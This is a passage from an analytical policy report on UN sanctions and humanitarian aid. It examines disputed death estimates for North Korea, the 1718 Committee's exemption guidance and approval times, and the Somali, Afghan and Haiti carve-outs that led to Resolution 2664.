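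The two publications also differ on the water programme. The August article puts the number of people not reached at 265,000, while the October table puts it at 91,891. The two figures add up to exactly 356,891, the number of people targeted, so one of them is apparently the number who were reached. Both publications give 703 deaths, but although one figure is almost three times the other, it is unclear which was used in the calculation.

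### How much was due to exemption delays

Park, Kim and Jong attributed 87 per cent of the deaths to funding shortfalls and the rest, 535, to exemption delays. They had no data on how many people each delay affected. Instead they assumed that every programme ran at half capacity while it waited for an exemption, and that the wait lasted 99 days:

deaths due to delays = all estimated deaths × 1/2 × 99/365

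This comes to 13.6 per cent of the deaths in each programme, or 95 of the 703 in water and sanitation. The figure of 95 comes from the formula, and nobody traced those deaths to a late shipment of pumps or filters.

Using one formula for all four programmes has at least two problems. Food and medicines did not require exemptions, so it is doubtful that the wait for permission halved the distribution of vitamin A. The 99-day average also covers charities such as Concern Worldwide, while the four programmes belonged to UN agencies, whose waits may have been shorter or longer.

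The assumption also fits poorly with the number of people the UN reached. A programme that ran at half capacity for 99 days would miss about 13.6 per cent of its target for the year, unless it caught up later. The vitamin A programme would have missed about 217,000 children, but it missed only 83,565 for all reasons combined. The malnutrition programme would have missed about 8,100 children, but it missed 5,000. For these two programmes, the disruption must have been smaller than the formula assumes, or they must have made up some of the shortfall later.

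Park, Kim and Jong described their estimate as a way to "reframe the thinking about sanctions" and did not present it as an accurate death count. Féron and colleagues were more confident and wrote that one could make the estimate "with reasonable certainty". The evidence does not justify that confidence, especially for the 535 deaths. The delays plausibly caused deaths, because some of the late goods were medical or provided clean water, but nobody has reliably measured how many.

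### Funding, American sanctions and North Korea's own policies

Most of the 3,968 deaths can be attributed to UN sanctions only if sanctions are why donors gave so little. The UN asked for $111 million for North Korea in 2018 and received $27.2 million. Ryder, Ham and Park see a link between sanctions and such shortfalls. They found that an average of 57.3 per cent of the UN's appeals went unfunded from 2011 to 2014, when there were fewer than 20 new sanctions listings a year, and 72.6 per cent from 2016 to 2018, when there were more than 80.

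Open Nuclear Network's *The impact of sanctions on humanitarian assistance* disputes that link. Aid to North Korea increased between 2006 and 2013, while UN sanctions were in force. After 2014, before the Council adopted the sectoral bans, it fell to just under $40 million a year, and it stayed near that level until 2021. The article attributes the fall to aid agencies no longer considering North Korea an emergency and having more urgent crises elsewhere. This explanation fits the timing better than a comparison of two short periods does, although fear of sanctions may still have discouraged some donors after 2016.

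The United States can penalise foreign banks that do business with North Korea, and Open Nuclear Network regards this as the main reason aid agencies could not find a bank. American charities also needed US government licences and special passports for their staff. The 1718 Committee could not waive any of these US measures. The estimate does not separate their effects from those of UN sanctions, and it leaves out the loss of the banking channel for lack of data.

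One case in the October report shows how easily the causes can be confused. Ignis Community, a charity whose co-founder helped write the report, built a centre in Pyongyang for children with cerebral palsy and autism. The report attributes a delay in opening the centre since 2016 to the metals ban in Resolution 2397. But the Council adopted that ban only in December 2017, so something else must have caused the first part of the delay. In February 2017, the charity's bank had asked it to close its accounts.

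North Korea's government also made aid work harder. It restricted contact between foreign organisations and their local partners, and required several layers of approval for activities inside the country. The estimate ignores these obstacles, because it assumes the UN would have completed every programme if it had received enough money. In 2022 the Panel of Experts found "little doubt" that UN sanctions had unintentionally worsened humanitarian conditions, according to Ryder, Ham and Park. But the panel also blamed the government's economic mismanagement and acknowledged that the effect of sanctions was hard to isolate.

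The death toll could also be higher than the estimate. Park, Kim and Jong left out charities' projects and some UN programmes, and had no data on malnutrition, vitamin A or water for people over five. They did not try to measure the effect of sanctions on North Korea's own economy.

Open Nuclear Network considers that last effect much more serious than the delays to aid. The sectoral bans limited imports of fuel, farm machinery and spare parts, and Open Nuclear Network blames them for a sharp fall in food production. It calculates that North Korea was 1.5 million tonnes short of the grain it needed in 2018/19. Weather probably contributed, since Ryder, Ham and Park attribute part of the economy's slight recovery in 2019 to better weather. However much of the shortfall was due to sanctions, faster exemptions would have done little for the harvest, because North Korean farms could not apply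 for them.

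## The 2018 guidance and the faster approvals of 2018 to 2021

Quicker exemptions would at least help the foreign aid organisations that could apply for them. The American proposal for clearer instructions became Implementation Assistance Notice No. 7, which the 1718 Committee adopted on 6 August 2018. The Netherlands chaired the committee that year, and its deputy ambassador, Lise Gregoire-van Haaren, hoped the guidance would make clear how to deliver aid without breaching sanctions, according to NK News' *UNSC backs new measures on humanitarian exceptions from North Korea sanctions*. (NK News is a news site that specialises in North Korea.)

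In 2019 the committee approved more than twice as many requests as in 2018, and approved them much faster. The guidance may have helped, but the United States was also reconsidering its policy on aid to North Korea at the time.

### What an applicant had to supply

Until August 2018 applicants had little to go on except paragraph 25 of Resolution 2397, which does not explain what a request should contain. The original guidance, much of which Do reproduces, recommended a letter that covered:

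- the kind of aid, the North Korean recipients and how the organisation had chosen them;
- why the aid needed an exemption;
- the goods and services it would provide over the next six months, with quantities and specifications;
- the planned dates, routes, means of transport and ports;
- all the parties to the transfer that the applicant could identify at that point;
- the payments involved;
- the measures to prevent diversion.

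The applicant also had to attach a list of every item it planned to send, with quantities and shipment dates.

A charity that wanted to install water pumps in ten clinics would therefore have to choose the pumps, plan a route and work out how to pay for everything before it knew whether it would be allowed to send them. But a complete request gave committee members less reason to place a hold while they asked for more information.

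Do found the instructions much more detailed than those of other sanctions committees, and argued that aid organisations should see them as a help rather than an obstacle.

### Three routes to the committee

Most charities had to first ask a government to submit their request, because the resolutions bind states. If no government could, they could turn to the Resident Coordinator, the UN's senior official in North Korea. If that office could not help either, they could write to the committee's secretary, who would forward the request if it was complete, the aid was humanitarian, and the charity had either delivered aid before or had national recognition.

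From the start, a few organisations could write to the committee directly. In 2018 these were UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, and the International Olympic Committee.

Governments could take longer than the committee, as one did with the milk-processing equipment in 2018. In the 2020 version of the guidance, the committee recommended that governments tell applicants how long they would need and update them frequently, but it did not set a time limit.

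### The update of November 2020

The committee revised the guidance on 30 November 2020 and again in June 2023. The full 2020 text is in the UN Security Council's *Implementation Assistance Notice No. 7* (2018), and the committee summarised the changes in the United Nations' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Approves Updates to Notice on Exemption Procedure* (2020).

| | August 2018 | November 2020 |
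|---|---|---|
| Standard length of an exemption | Six months | Nine months, or longer if the applicant can justify it |
| Requests and shipments | A request about every six months | No more than three shipments per project every nine months, where practicable |
| Who can apply directly | UN agencies, the two Red Cross bodies and the International Olympic Committee | Also any organisation with at least two exemptions in the past 18 months, and anyone sending urgent emergency aid |
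| Faster review | No special procedure | For extensions, amendments and urgent emergency aid |
| Description of goods | Quantities and relevant specifications | Also make, model and manufacturer where possible, and approximate value |
| Help for applicants | Written instructions | Also two optional templates and access to past applications whose authors agree to share them |
| Deadline for the committee's decision | None | None |

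The longer period was probably the most useful change. An organisation with a six-month exemption had to buy, ship and clear its goods in that time or ask for an extension. The three-shipment limit was only a recommendation, but it encouraged organisations to send fewer, larger consignments, which is awkward for a project that needs spare parts at short notice.

The 2020 version also added some paperwork. Besides the make and value of the goods, applicants now had to name the North Korean bodies involved, as far as they could identify them. If a supplier replaced one model of pump with another, the applicant had to report the change for the committee to review. Applicants who lacked some of the information could explain why and say when they would provide it.

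Christoph Heusgen, the German ambassador who chaired the committee in 2019 and 2020, called the update "a small success" that met the concerns of aid organisations. His remarks appear in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 18 December 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (2020).

### No deadline, and holds as before

Neither version set a deadline for the committee's decisions. In the 2020 text, the committee said only that it would "endeavor" to process requests as quickly as possible and reach decisions "within a reasonable timeframe", in line with its general guidelines. Those guidelines allow any member to object or place a hold.

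In 2020 the committee gave its members two working days, instead of the usual five, to respond to exemption requests for COVID-19 aid, but any member that responded in time could still place a hold of the usual length.

In its report to the UN Security Council (2019), the Panel of Experts recommended that the committee put a time limit on its discussions of humanitarian requests. It also proposed a "whitelist", similar to the green list for Iraq, of harmless goods that aid organisations often use but that fall under the ban on machinery, vehicles and metals. The 1718 Committee included neither proposal in its 2020 update, so organisations still needed the consent of all fifteen members to send basic items such as shovels.

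### Approvals and waiting times

The committee granted 15 approvals under paragraph 25 in 2018, according to its annual report to the UN Security Council, and 38 in 2019, according to NK News's coverage of the next annual report. In 2020, the committee's chair gave running totals of 64 on 22 June (UN Security Council, *Chair's statement*, 2020) and 75 on 9 November (UN Security Council, second *Chair's statement*, 2020). Subtracting the approvals from earlier years gives approximate figures for 2020.

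| Period | Approvals |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 15 |
| 2019 | 38 |
| 1 January to 22 June 2020 | About 11 |
| 23 June to 9 November 2020 | About 11 |

Other counts differ slightly. Security Council Report's *DPRK Panel of Experts* (2019) gives a total of 18 as of the start of 2019. That total may include two approvals from 2018 that the committee listed separately, one concerning a bank account and the other a joint venture.

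The increase began early in 2019. The UN Panel of Experts counted 16 approvals between February and about the end of July, more than in the whole of 2018. Early in the year, the panel had counted a backlog of only seven requests, so even if the committee later approved all seven, at least 30 of the 38 approvals in 2019 must have been for newer requests. Aid organisations were therefore applying more often, and the committee was approving more of what they sent.

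But the number of approvals is a poor measure of how much aid the committee allowed. One approval might cover a few wheelchairs and another a year's supplies for several hospitals. The length of an exemption also affects the count. An organisation with a continuous programme needs six exemptions every three years if each lasts six months, but only four if each lasts nine. The change in November 2020 could therefore have reduced the number of approvals by a third without reducing the amount of aid.

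Waiting times are a better guide to the committee's own performance. In its report to the UN Security Council (2020), the panel found that the time to approve an exemption had fallen by 71 per cent in 2019. If the baseline was the 99-day average for 2018, the new average was about 29 days. The committee took a similar time, 27 days, on the wheelchair request of January 2019.

This was a large improvement, but 29 days is still about four times as long as a request needs if every member stays silent for five working days. Some requests must therefore have met questions, holds or delays before they reached the members. The panel had described the 2019 approval time as the time from receiving a request to approving it. If it used the same measure for the 71 per cent, the figure leaves out the weeks or months that a charity's request spent with a government, where the wheelchair request had already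 waited 83 days.

### Better paperwork or a change in American policy

After the guidance was issued, applicants who had been unsure of the rules knew what information to send and where to send it, and members received files in a similar format. This probably saved both sides time. It may also explain part of the rise in applications, because an organisation is more likely to apply when it knows how.

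The timing, however, is weak evidence that the guidance caused the faster approvals. Aid agencies were still complaining of delays nearly six months after it was adopted. Approvals sped up in 2019, although the committee did not change the text until November 2020. Some of the lag may be because aid organisations needed a few months to learn the new format and prepare better requests, but that hardly explains the delay to requests that a member had been blocking for months.

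American policy changed shortly before the number of approvals rose. NK News noted that the low number of approvals in 2018 came amid complaints of US obstruction. In December 2018 Stephen Biegun, the US special representative for North Korea, announced that Washington would review its policy on humanitarian aid to the country. Under the consensus rule, a shift by one government can release many requests if no other member objects.

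This explanation also has gaps, because the committee does not publish its members' holds and outsiders cannot count how many the United States placed in 2018 or lifted in 2019. The two explanations also overlap somewhat, since the United States had proposed the guidance. American officials may have wanted fuller applications so that they could approve aid without worrying about diversion.

Other members also wanted change. According to Security Council Report, in early 2019 Russia wanted the resolution renewing the panel's mandate to mention the humanitarian impact of sanctions, and wanted the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, to brief the Council on this twice a year. The United States replied that such matters did not belong in a technical resolution. The two countries seem to have settled on a simple renewal, and committee members agreed in principle to hear from OCHA regularly. By early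 2020 the panel described twice-yearly briefings by UN agencies as existing practice. These briefings may have made long delays harder to defend, but they began too late to explain the first approvals of 2019.

According to the panel's report to the UN Security Council, North Korea resumed missile tests in May 2019 and had launched at least 25 missiles by the end of November. The committee continued to approve aid throughout that period, so the improvement did not depend on North Korea behaving better either. Whatever had changed in Washington apparently persisted despite the tests.

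The committee's other work also suggests that its members' attitudes mattered more than the paperwork. In 2019 it approved 38 humanitarian exemptions but added no names to its sanctions list, according to NK News. Both kinds of decision required consensus, which members reached on aid but not on new listings. A better application form would not have settled the disagreement over listings. Heusgen said some members blocked action despite ample evidence against people and companies that were evading sanctions, and he concluded that this put the consensus rule itself in serious question.

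Most likely, American policy accounts for most of the fall in waiting times, while the guidance made requests easier to prepare and quicker to check. The evidence is circumstantial, and a full list of holds could overturn this explanation. But the guidance clearly could not guarantee quick decisions by itself, since approvals almost stopped in 2025 while a later version was in force.

### Fast approvals for a closed border

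North Korea closed its border in early 2020 to keep out COVID-19. In response, the committee used its two-day procedure and, in some cases, lengthened exemptions from six months to as much as a year because factories and shipping companies were behind schedule. By 9 November it had approved nine COVID-related requests in this way.

These nine were among roughly 22 approvals up to that date, so only about 13 were for other aid, compared with 38 approvals in the whole of 2019. The committee's chair reported that it had approved the vast majority of requests since 2018, so the committee does not appear to have caused the decline. Organisations had less reason to apply when they could not get goods or staff into the country, and those with longer exemptions did not need to renew them as soon.

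For the same reason, the quick decisions of 2020 are weak evidence of how the guidance would have worked under a normal workload. The committee had fewer requests to consider, and many were for pandemic protection supplies, which few governments would want to be seen blocking. A request for tractors or drilling equipment would have been a harder test of the guidance.

Approval no longer guaranteed delivery either. Heusgen told the Council in December 2020 that aid was piling up on the Chinese side of the border because North Korea would not let it in. He argued that the committee had done its part and that the North Korean government was now responsible. That was a fair description of the immediate obstacle, but it left the complaints about earlier delays unresolved. A charity that waited through 2018 for permission could have lost its last chance to deliver before the border closed.

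### Paying for aid

An exemption from the committee did not help an organisation find a bank. The UN's banking channel had collapsed in 2017, and the panel reported in August 2019 that nobody had restored it. In early 2020 the panel said that organisations had suspended or abandoned projects as a result, and that staff faced risks because they had no reliable way to move money. It urged the committee to look for other banks that could handle the transfers.

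In the November 2020 guidance, the committee acknowledged an "urgent need" for a stable banking channel and said it was working to create one, but it did not name a bank or set a date. It also reminded organisations to obey national limits on carrying cash, although some aid workers had turned to cash because bank transfers had stopped.

The committee could authorise a payment under UN sanctions, but it could not order a bank to process it or protect the bank from American penalties. The panel found that some banks did not distinguish between UN sanctions and those of individual countries, so the committee's approval did little to reassure them. The committee published its approvals so that banks, suppliers and customs officers could check them without relying on the applicant. Publication may have helped an organisation that had already found a willing bank, but it gave other banks no reason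 to enter a market they considered too risky.

### The burden on small organisations

The panel continued to criticise the procedure after approvals sped up. In early 2020 it warned that complicated applications and delays could still hold up funding and alter deliveries. It asked the committee to be more flexible about technical specifications, the parties to a shipment and how often organisations had to apply. It had made almost the same request a year earlier.

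Critics had reason to fear that the procedure would deter small organisations. A UN agency can spread the cost of an application over a large programme and employ people who know the rules. A charity that sends one container a year has to prepare much the same file for far less aid. If it needs the list of goods in Chinese for customs, it has to provide the translation itself.

The direct route introduced in 2020 mainly helped organisations that already knew the system. To qualify outside an emergency, a charity needed at least two exemptions in the previous 18 months. A charity that sent aid once a year might never meet that condition, and a new applicant could not meet it. Both would normally have to go through a government first, and some of the longest delays had occurred at that stage. The templates and examples of successful applications probably helped these charities more, since they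 could copy a format that had already worked.

Some organisations may have been put off applying. Do describes a wider objection, that written exemptions can lead people to believe all aid needs written approval, even aid that sanctions do not restrict. Applicants were already asking the committee to approve food and medicine as a precaution, and longer instructions could strengthen that habit. Do favoured improving exemptions over abolishing them, and discussed a standing exception like the one the Council had created for Somalia, under which organisations did not have to apply.

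## Standing carve-outs from Somalia in 2010 to the vote on Resolution 2664 in 2022

The Security Council adopted its first standing carve-out for humanitarian work in March 2010, for Somalia, eight years before the 1718 Committee issued its guidance on North Korea. The Council made similar exceptions for Afghanistan in 2021 and Haiti in 2022, and in December 2022 it adopted Resolution 2664, which extended the exception to all UN asset freezes.

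### Somalia in 2010

By mid-2009 Somalia's food supply was at its worst since 1992, and 3.64 million people, 49 per cent of the population, needed help, according to DARA's *Somalia Crisis Report* (2010). Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group at war with the government, held much of the south. It accused aid agencies of spying, and its fighters looted their offices. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, suspended its work in the south, citing unacceptable conditions, threats and attacks.

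Resolution 1844 of 2008 created an asset freeze for Somalia. If the sanctions committee listed Al-Shabaab or its commanders, an aid convoy that paid a toll at one of the group's checkpoints could breach the freeze.

The Council had good reason to worry that aid was being diverted. A week before it acted, the UN Monitoring Group on Somalia (2010), a team of experts that investigated sanctions violations, reported on the diversion of WFP food. WFP hired one organisation to transport the food and another, the implementing partner, to distribute it and certify that it had arrived. People the experts interviewed said that when the two colluded, about 30 per cent of a consignment went to the implementing partner and local WFP staff, 10 per cent to the transporter, 5 to 10 per cent to the armed group that controlled the area, and the rest to the intended recipients. The experts did not estimate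 how often partners and transporters colluded, so these figures don't show what share of Somalia's food aid was lost overall.

WFP's board then asked its external auditor to review the Somali operation. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report of the External Auditor on WFP Operations in Somalia* (2011) corrected both sides. The Monitoring Group had put WFP's 2009 transport budget at about $200 million and said that three contractors received 80 per cent of the business. The auditors found that the budget was about $82 million and the three contractors' share was 66 per cent.

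But the auditors also rejected WFP's more reassuring account. WFP's inspectors had estimated that 10 per cent of the food distributed in and around Mogadishu ended up in markets, because recipients sold part of their rations. They based this on six shops in one Mogadishu market and a few days of tracking in three border towns. The auditors thought the true share might be higher, and they doubted that recipients were the only source, since some marked bags had reached the border very soon after distribution. Nobody had a reliable figure for diversion when the carve-out began.

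### The terms of the first carve-out

The Council unanimously adopted the carve-out as paragraph 5 of Resolution 1916, reproduced in UN Press' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Group Monitoring Weapons Bans in Somalia, Eritrea* (2010). It allowed payments needed for the timely delivery of "urgently needed humanitarian assistance". It covered only UN agencies, humanitarian organisations with observer status at the General Assembly (such as the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC), and their implementing partners.

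In the same resolution, the Council condemned armed groups' misuse of aid. It limited the carve-out to twelve months, promised to review it every 120 days, and told the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia to report on the same schedule. The International Peace Institute's Global Observatory links the carve-out to the Somali famine of 2011, but the Council had adopted it more than a year before the famine began. Although the carve-out could remove a legal risk for agencies, Al-Shabaab could still refuse to let them in.

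UN humanitarian officials wrote 17 reports on Somalia between July 2010 and October 2022, about every four months at first and once a year from 2015. The reports described aid in areas Al-Shabaab controlled, obstacles to access, and what agencies were doing to prevent the "politicization, misuse, and misappropriation" of aid. The same officials also coordinated the aid, so they knew the operation well but had an interest in keeping the carve-out.

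The Council also kept the carve-out. At a review in November 2010, it found that the measure was still necessary (UN News' *Somalia* (2010)). In 2020 it removed the time limit and explicitly included charities that took part in the UN's response plan for Somalia. Until then, any permanent member could have ended the carve-out by blocking its renewal, and none did. This suggests that the Council considered the risk acceptable, but it is weak evidence of how much aid was diverted.

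### Afghanistan and Haiti

For more than a decade, Somalia had the only standing humanitarian carve-out. When the Taliban took power in Afghanistan in August 2021, people whose assets the UN had frozen began running the government. Aid agencies could hardly work there without paying taxes or fees to government ministries. Britain's ambassador, Woodward, told the Council in *This resolution will save lives* that over 20 million Afghans, half the population, needed urgent help.

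Council members negotiated from October to December while UN bodies, the ICRC and large charities lobbied them. According to the ICRC (2022), one diplomat said the difficulty was avoiding a "windfall" to the Taliban. The United States proposed the text, although, as the security research group The Soufan Center (2022) noted, it had traditionally opposed humanitarian exemptions in counterterrorism sanctions. The Council adopted the text unanimously as Resolution 2615 on 22 December 2021.

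Resolution 2653 of October 2022 imposed sanctions on Haiti's gangs. For the first time, the Council put a carve-out in the same resolution as the asset freeze, instead of adding it years later.

| | Somalia, 2010 | Afghanistan, 2021 | Haiti, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Urgently needed humanitarian assistance | Humanitarian assistance and other activities that support basic human needs | Urgently needed humanitarian assistance and other activities that support basic human needs |
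| Who can rely on it | UN agencies, humanitarian organisations with observer status, and their implementing partners | Anyone doing the work | As for Somalia, including charities in the UN response plan for Haiti |
| Transactions covered | Payments | Payments, the processing of payments, and goods and services | Payments |
| Time limit | Twelve months, with a review every 120 days | None, but a planned review after one year | None of its own |

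The Afghan text was by far the broadest. "Basic human needs" can include longer-term work, such as keeping a water system running, as well as emergency relief. The text also covered payment processing, which protected banks, and the provision of goods and services, which protected suppliers. It did not list eligible organisations, so a small local charity had the same protection as a UN agency. For Haiti, the Council kept the phrase about basic needs but returned to listing eligible organisations and covering only payments. Resolution 2664 later combined the broad Afghan wording on work and transactions with a list of organisations.

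### The case for one rule

In February 2022 a UN official told the Security Council that its sanctions on Libya, Yemen and North Korea still used case-by-case exemptions. The 1718 Committee, which oversees the North Korea sanctions, had approved 85 of the 100 requests it had received since 2017, according to the debate record, *General issues relating to sanctions* (UN Security Council, 2022).

Aid agencies complained mainly about what asset freezes did before anyone made a request, which that approval rate does not measure. The Global Observatory's *Milestone in the Security Council* (2022) says donors and banks went beyond what the law required for fear of a breach, and agencies avoided some work for the same reason. In countries such as Syria, Somalia and Yemen, agencies and banks also had to follow several overlapping sets of sanctions, according to *Landmark UN resolution may enable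 safer and more efficient humanitarian and peacebuilding* (2022) from Bond, a network of British aid organisations. One rule for all UN asset freezes would at least simplify the UN's part of these sanctions.

Russia organised the debate as Council president that month. It invited members to consider standing exemptions for humanitarian organisations, and wanted exemptions to apply to arms embargoes, travel restrictions and aviation bans as well as financial sanctions (Security Council Report's *Debate on "General Issues Relating to Sanctions"* (2022)). China proposed a standing exemption for "certain humanitarian agencies".

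Several parties took or received credit for Resolution 2664. China said Ireland and the United States had responded to others' appeals, while Russia said its own calls had finally been heeded. The Irish government's *Ireland and US lead on landmark UN Security Council resolution* (2022) states that Ireland and the United States started the negotiations. Chatham House's *Humanitarian exceptions* (2022) credits the "relentless engagement" of humanitarian organisations.

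The change in American policy probably mattered most. Aid organisations had campaigned for more than a decade, and the United States had been among the governments most reluctant to agree. According to the Global Observatory, the policy changed because Washington now had foreign policy priorities that outweighed counterterrorism. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, gave a simpler reason, that aid organisations had explained the problem and asked for a standard carve-out.

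### Five weeks of drafting

Ireland and the United States circulated their first draft on 2 November 2022. Security Council Report's *Vote on Resolution Establishing a Standing Humanitarian Carve-out to UN Sanctions Regimes* (2022) reconstructs the private talks.

The hardest question was whether the exemption should cover the 1267 regime, the UN sanctions on ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida. China, France, India, Kenya and Russia feared that aid would reach terrorists. They argued that the risk was greater than under other sanctions because the listed people and groups were spread over many countries. Some of these five states would have preferred to deal with each set of sanctions separately.

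Brazil, Mexico, Norway and the United Kingdom wanted the carve-out to be as broad as possible. Some of them argued that it would not be effective if it omitted the 1267 regime, because so many names were listed in so many places. There was also a security argument that including the regime could make it easier to impose sanctions on groups such as Al-Shabaab. According to The Global Observatory, many states had been unwilling to list Al-Shabaab under the 1267 regime because they feared the effect on aid.

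The second draft included the 1267 regime and provided for a review after two years. This did not satisfy the sceptics, so the third draft applied the carve-out to that regime for only two years unless the Council extended it. France and India had wanted one year. Unlike a review, an expiry date allowed any permanent member to end the carve-out for that regime by vetoing an extension.

Members also disagreed about who the exemption should cover. China and Russia wanted a short list of organisations, consistent with China's February proposal for "certain" agencies. Other members wanted a wide range of groups. The drafters kept most of their original list but removed contractors.

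China and Russia pressed for the resolution to deal with other UN sanctions and with "unilateral coercive measures", their term for sanctions that states impose without the UN. They obtained a request for the Secretary-General to report on the humanitarian effects of all UN sanctions, including arms embargoes and travel bans, and a statement that the Council was ready to adjust or end sanctions as circumstances changed. The drafters did not accept their language on unilateral sanctions.

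On 6 December, China and Russia objected to the third draft before the deadline for comments. Such an objection would have stopped a proposal in a sanctions committee, but in the Council the drafters could revise the text and put it to a vote without asking again whether everyone agreed. They did so three days later.

### The vote and the reservations

The Council adopted Resolution 2664 on 9 December 2022 by 14 votes to none, with India abstaining. Fifty-three states co-sponsored it, including seven of the Council's fifteen members. France co-sponsored it despite its earlier concerns, but China, Russia, India and the United Arab Emirates did not. The meeting record, which has the same title as the February one (*General issues relating to sanctions*, 2022), sets out their positions.

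The United Arab Emirates voted in favour but warned that "some genuine humanitarian organizations may be left out". Its representative, Mohamed Abushahab, said that many different actors deliver aid, and was concerned that others would apply the resolution too cautiously. A bank, for example, might decide that it could safely serve only the organisations listed as eligible. Abushahab asked for regular reviews. The Afghan carve-out had no such list, which avoided this problem but gave governments less control over who used it.

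Russia's Anna Evstigneeva argued that the resolution did not address the main obstacle to aid, the threat of unilateral sanctions. She said that because of this threat, companies refused to supply or transport goods that the Council allowed, insurers would not cover the cargo and banks would not process the payments. She gave North Korea as an example. China's Geng Shuang said that the greatest legal and political risks to aid agencies came from unilateral sanctions, not the Council's.

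Both governments had other reasons to say this. Evstigneeva used part of her speech to attack Western sanctions on Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February. But the collapse of the UN's banking channel to North Korea in 2017, despite a UN exemption, supports their point, at least for that country. Neither speaker gave evidence that unilateral sanctions did more harm than UN sanctions overall. The difference would be hard to measure because many states base their national sanctions on the UN's.

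Geng also worried that the carve-out would make sanctions permanent. If sanctions did less harm to civilians, Council members might feel less pressure to lift them. This is a reasonable objection to any exception, although keeping aid difficult to deliver so that sanctions end sooner would be hard to justify to the people who need it.

### India's objection and the Somali record

India's ambassador, Ruchira Kamboj, was presiding over the Council that month and spoke last. She said there were "proven instances" of terrorist groups exploiting humanitarian carve-outs. Groups in India's neighbourhood, including some on the UN's lists, had reinvented themselves as charities to evade sanctions, raise money and recruit fighters, she said. India had asked for stronger reporting requirements and an active role for the 1267 regime's Monitoring Team of independent experts. Kamboj regretted that the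 final text did not fully provide them.

She did not name a group or give a figure in the speech. Evidence from Somalia, which had by far the longest-running carve-out, offers some support for her concerns. The Monitoring Group on Somalia found that armed groups took a share of aid, that fighters' families were registered as displaced people to receive rations, and that one of WFP's three main contractors supported armed opposition forces.

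In these cases, however, money and food reached armed groups through businesses, checkpoints and inflated lists of recipients. The Monitoring Group's findings on food aid included no case of a listed group setting up its own charity. The closest case involved a charity that certified a transport company's food deliveries, while a married couple ran the two organisations. The auditors agreed that this was a conflict of interest and confirmed that the company had made no deliveries to the charity since November 2009. The Monitoring Group suspected large-scale diversion but did not describe the charity as a front for a listed group.

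The Somali cases date from 2008 and 2009, so the carve-out of March 2010 cannot have caused them. They also don't show that an asset freeze without a carve-out fails to prevent diversion, because the freeze had hardly been used. In March 2010 the Monitoring Group was still urging the sanctions committee to list the people and entities that the group and member states had proposed. Testing Kamboj's claim would require knowing how much aid armed groups took before and after the carve-out, and the audit showed how poor the earlier figures were. The Global Observatory calls the proportion of charities that armed groups have exploited "relatively small" but doesn't give a number.

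The list of eligible organisations partly addresses India's fear of false charities. A sanctioned group cannot qualify just by calling itself a charity, because a charity must take part in a UN-coordinated aid effort or work for a covered organisation. But the Somali cases suggest a weakness in the list. The drafters removed contractors but kept implementing partners, who, along with local WFP staff, had reportedly taken the largest share of the food diverted in Somalia.

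India's request for independent monitoring has stronger support from Somalia, where outside experts and auditors found problems that WFP's own inspectors had missed or played down. An early draft of Resolution 2664 included a request for the Monitoring Team to supply information for briefings on how the carve-out was working, but the drafters removed it after some members questioned its practicality. The final text directs sanctions committees to watch for diversion. The Emergency Relief Coordinator, the UN's most senior humanitarian official, gives the yearly briefings, and the text only stresses the importance of considering any information the Monitoring Team provides.

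## What Resolution 2664 permits and what still needs consent

Resolution 2664 lets an aid organisation make a payment that would otherwise breach a UN asset freeze, without asking a sanctions committee for permission, if the payment meets the conditions in paragraph 1. These concern the type of transaction, its purpose, the organisation whose work it supports and the kind of sanction involved. *UN Security Council, Resolution 2664 on Humanitarian Exemptions to UN Sanctions Regime*, a teaching case by Konstandakis in the ICRC's online casebook, reproduces nearly the whole resolution.

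The International Peace Institute (2024) calls the carve-out "clear and well-defined", and much of it is, but the Council did not define "basic human needs" or "necessary", or say how the carve-out relates to laws against financing terrorism.

### Payments, banks and suppliers

Paragraph 1 permits providing, processing or paying funds and other assets, and providing goods and services. *Landmark UN Humanitarian Sanctions Exemption Is a Massive Win* (Crystal, 2023) lists payments that aid workers often cannot avoid, such as taxes, road tolls, utility bills and transport costs. An organisation can now make these payments even if the money goes to a listed person.

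The exception covers processing, goods and services, so it also protects companies that are not aid organisations. Chatham House says these include banks, insurers and freight companies. The drafters had removed contractors from the list of eligible organisations, so a haulage company can't use the exception for its own aid programme, but it can still carry food for a UN agency under the exception.

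States must still freeze whatever a listed person already owns. If an agency pays a listed port company to unload a ship, the company doesn't regain access to its frozen bank accounts. It is less clear what should happen to the new payment. If the company's bank must freeze the money on arrival, the company may refuse to do the work.

The sanctions committees for Libya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo both confirmed that the exception applies even when listed people benefit from the money, in the UN Security Council's *Implementation Assistance Notice # 7* (2023) and *Implementation Assistance Notice # 1* (2024), respectively. Neither committee explained whether the recipient can then spend it.

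### How far "basic human needs" reaches

The transaction must serve either the timely delivery of humanitarian assistance or "other activities that support basic human needs". Humanitarian assistance usually means relief such as food, water, health care and shelter. The Council took the phrase about basic needs from the Afghan carve-out and did not define it, noting only that needs differ from place to place.

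Chatham House favours a broad reading, based on what the phrase came to mean in Afghanistan. There it included work to keep health and education services running, preserve community systems and promote livelihoods and social cohesion. Chatham House describes these as essentially development programmes.

Crystal reads the resolution more narrowly, as covering humanitarian work but not the development and peacebuilding that often have to accompany it. Medicine, for example, is of limited use without a working hospital. Crystal also doubts that the exception gives the same freedom to protection work, meaning efforts to uphold civilians' rights and stop violations of the laws of war.

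The broad reading fits the text better for development work. If "other activities" meant only emergency relief, the phrase would add nothing to "humanitarian assistance". Repairing a town's water network or paying nurses at a clinic for several years plainly supports basic needs. Social cohesion is a harder case because a reconciliation workshop supports those needs only indirectly, if at all.

Crystal's doubts are more persuasive for peacebuilding and protection, but an asset freeze does not prohibit talking to a listed commander about the treatment of prisoners. Protection workers need the exception only when they provide something of value, for example by paying for the commander's travel to a meeting.

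The committees' guidance mostly repeats the resolution, so it settles little of this. The Libya committee did add that humanitarian assistance includes, but is not limited to, the activities in the UN's appeals for Libya. This should stop a bank from treating an appeal as a complete list of permitted work, but the committee didn't specify what else counts, which leaves governments some room to decide. According to Crystal, American licences extend to democracy promotion and peacebuilding, but the resolution does not oblige other states to go that far.

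### What "necessary" requires

The transaction must also be necessary for the aid. On a strict reading, an agency could pay a listed company only if nobody else could do the job. A looser reading would allow the payment if the agency needed the job done and the payment was an ordinary part of it.

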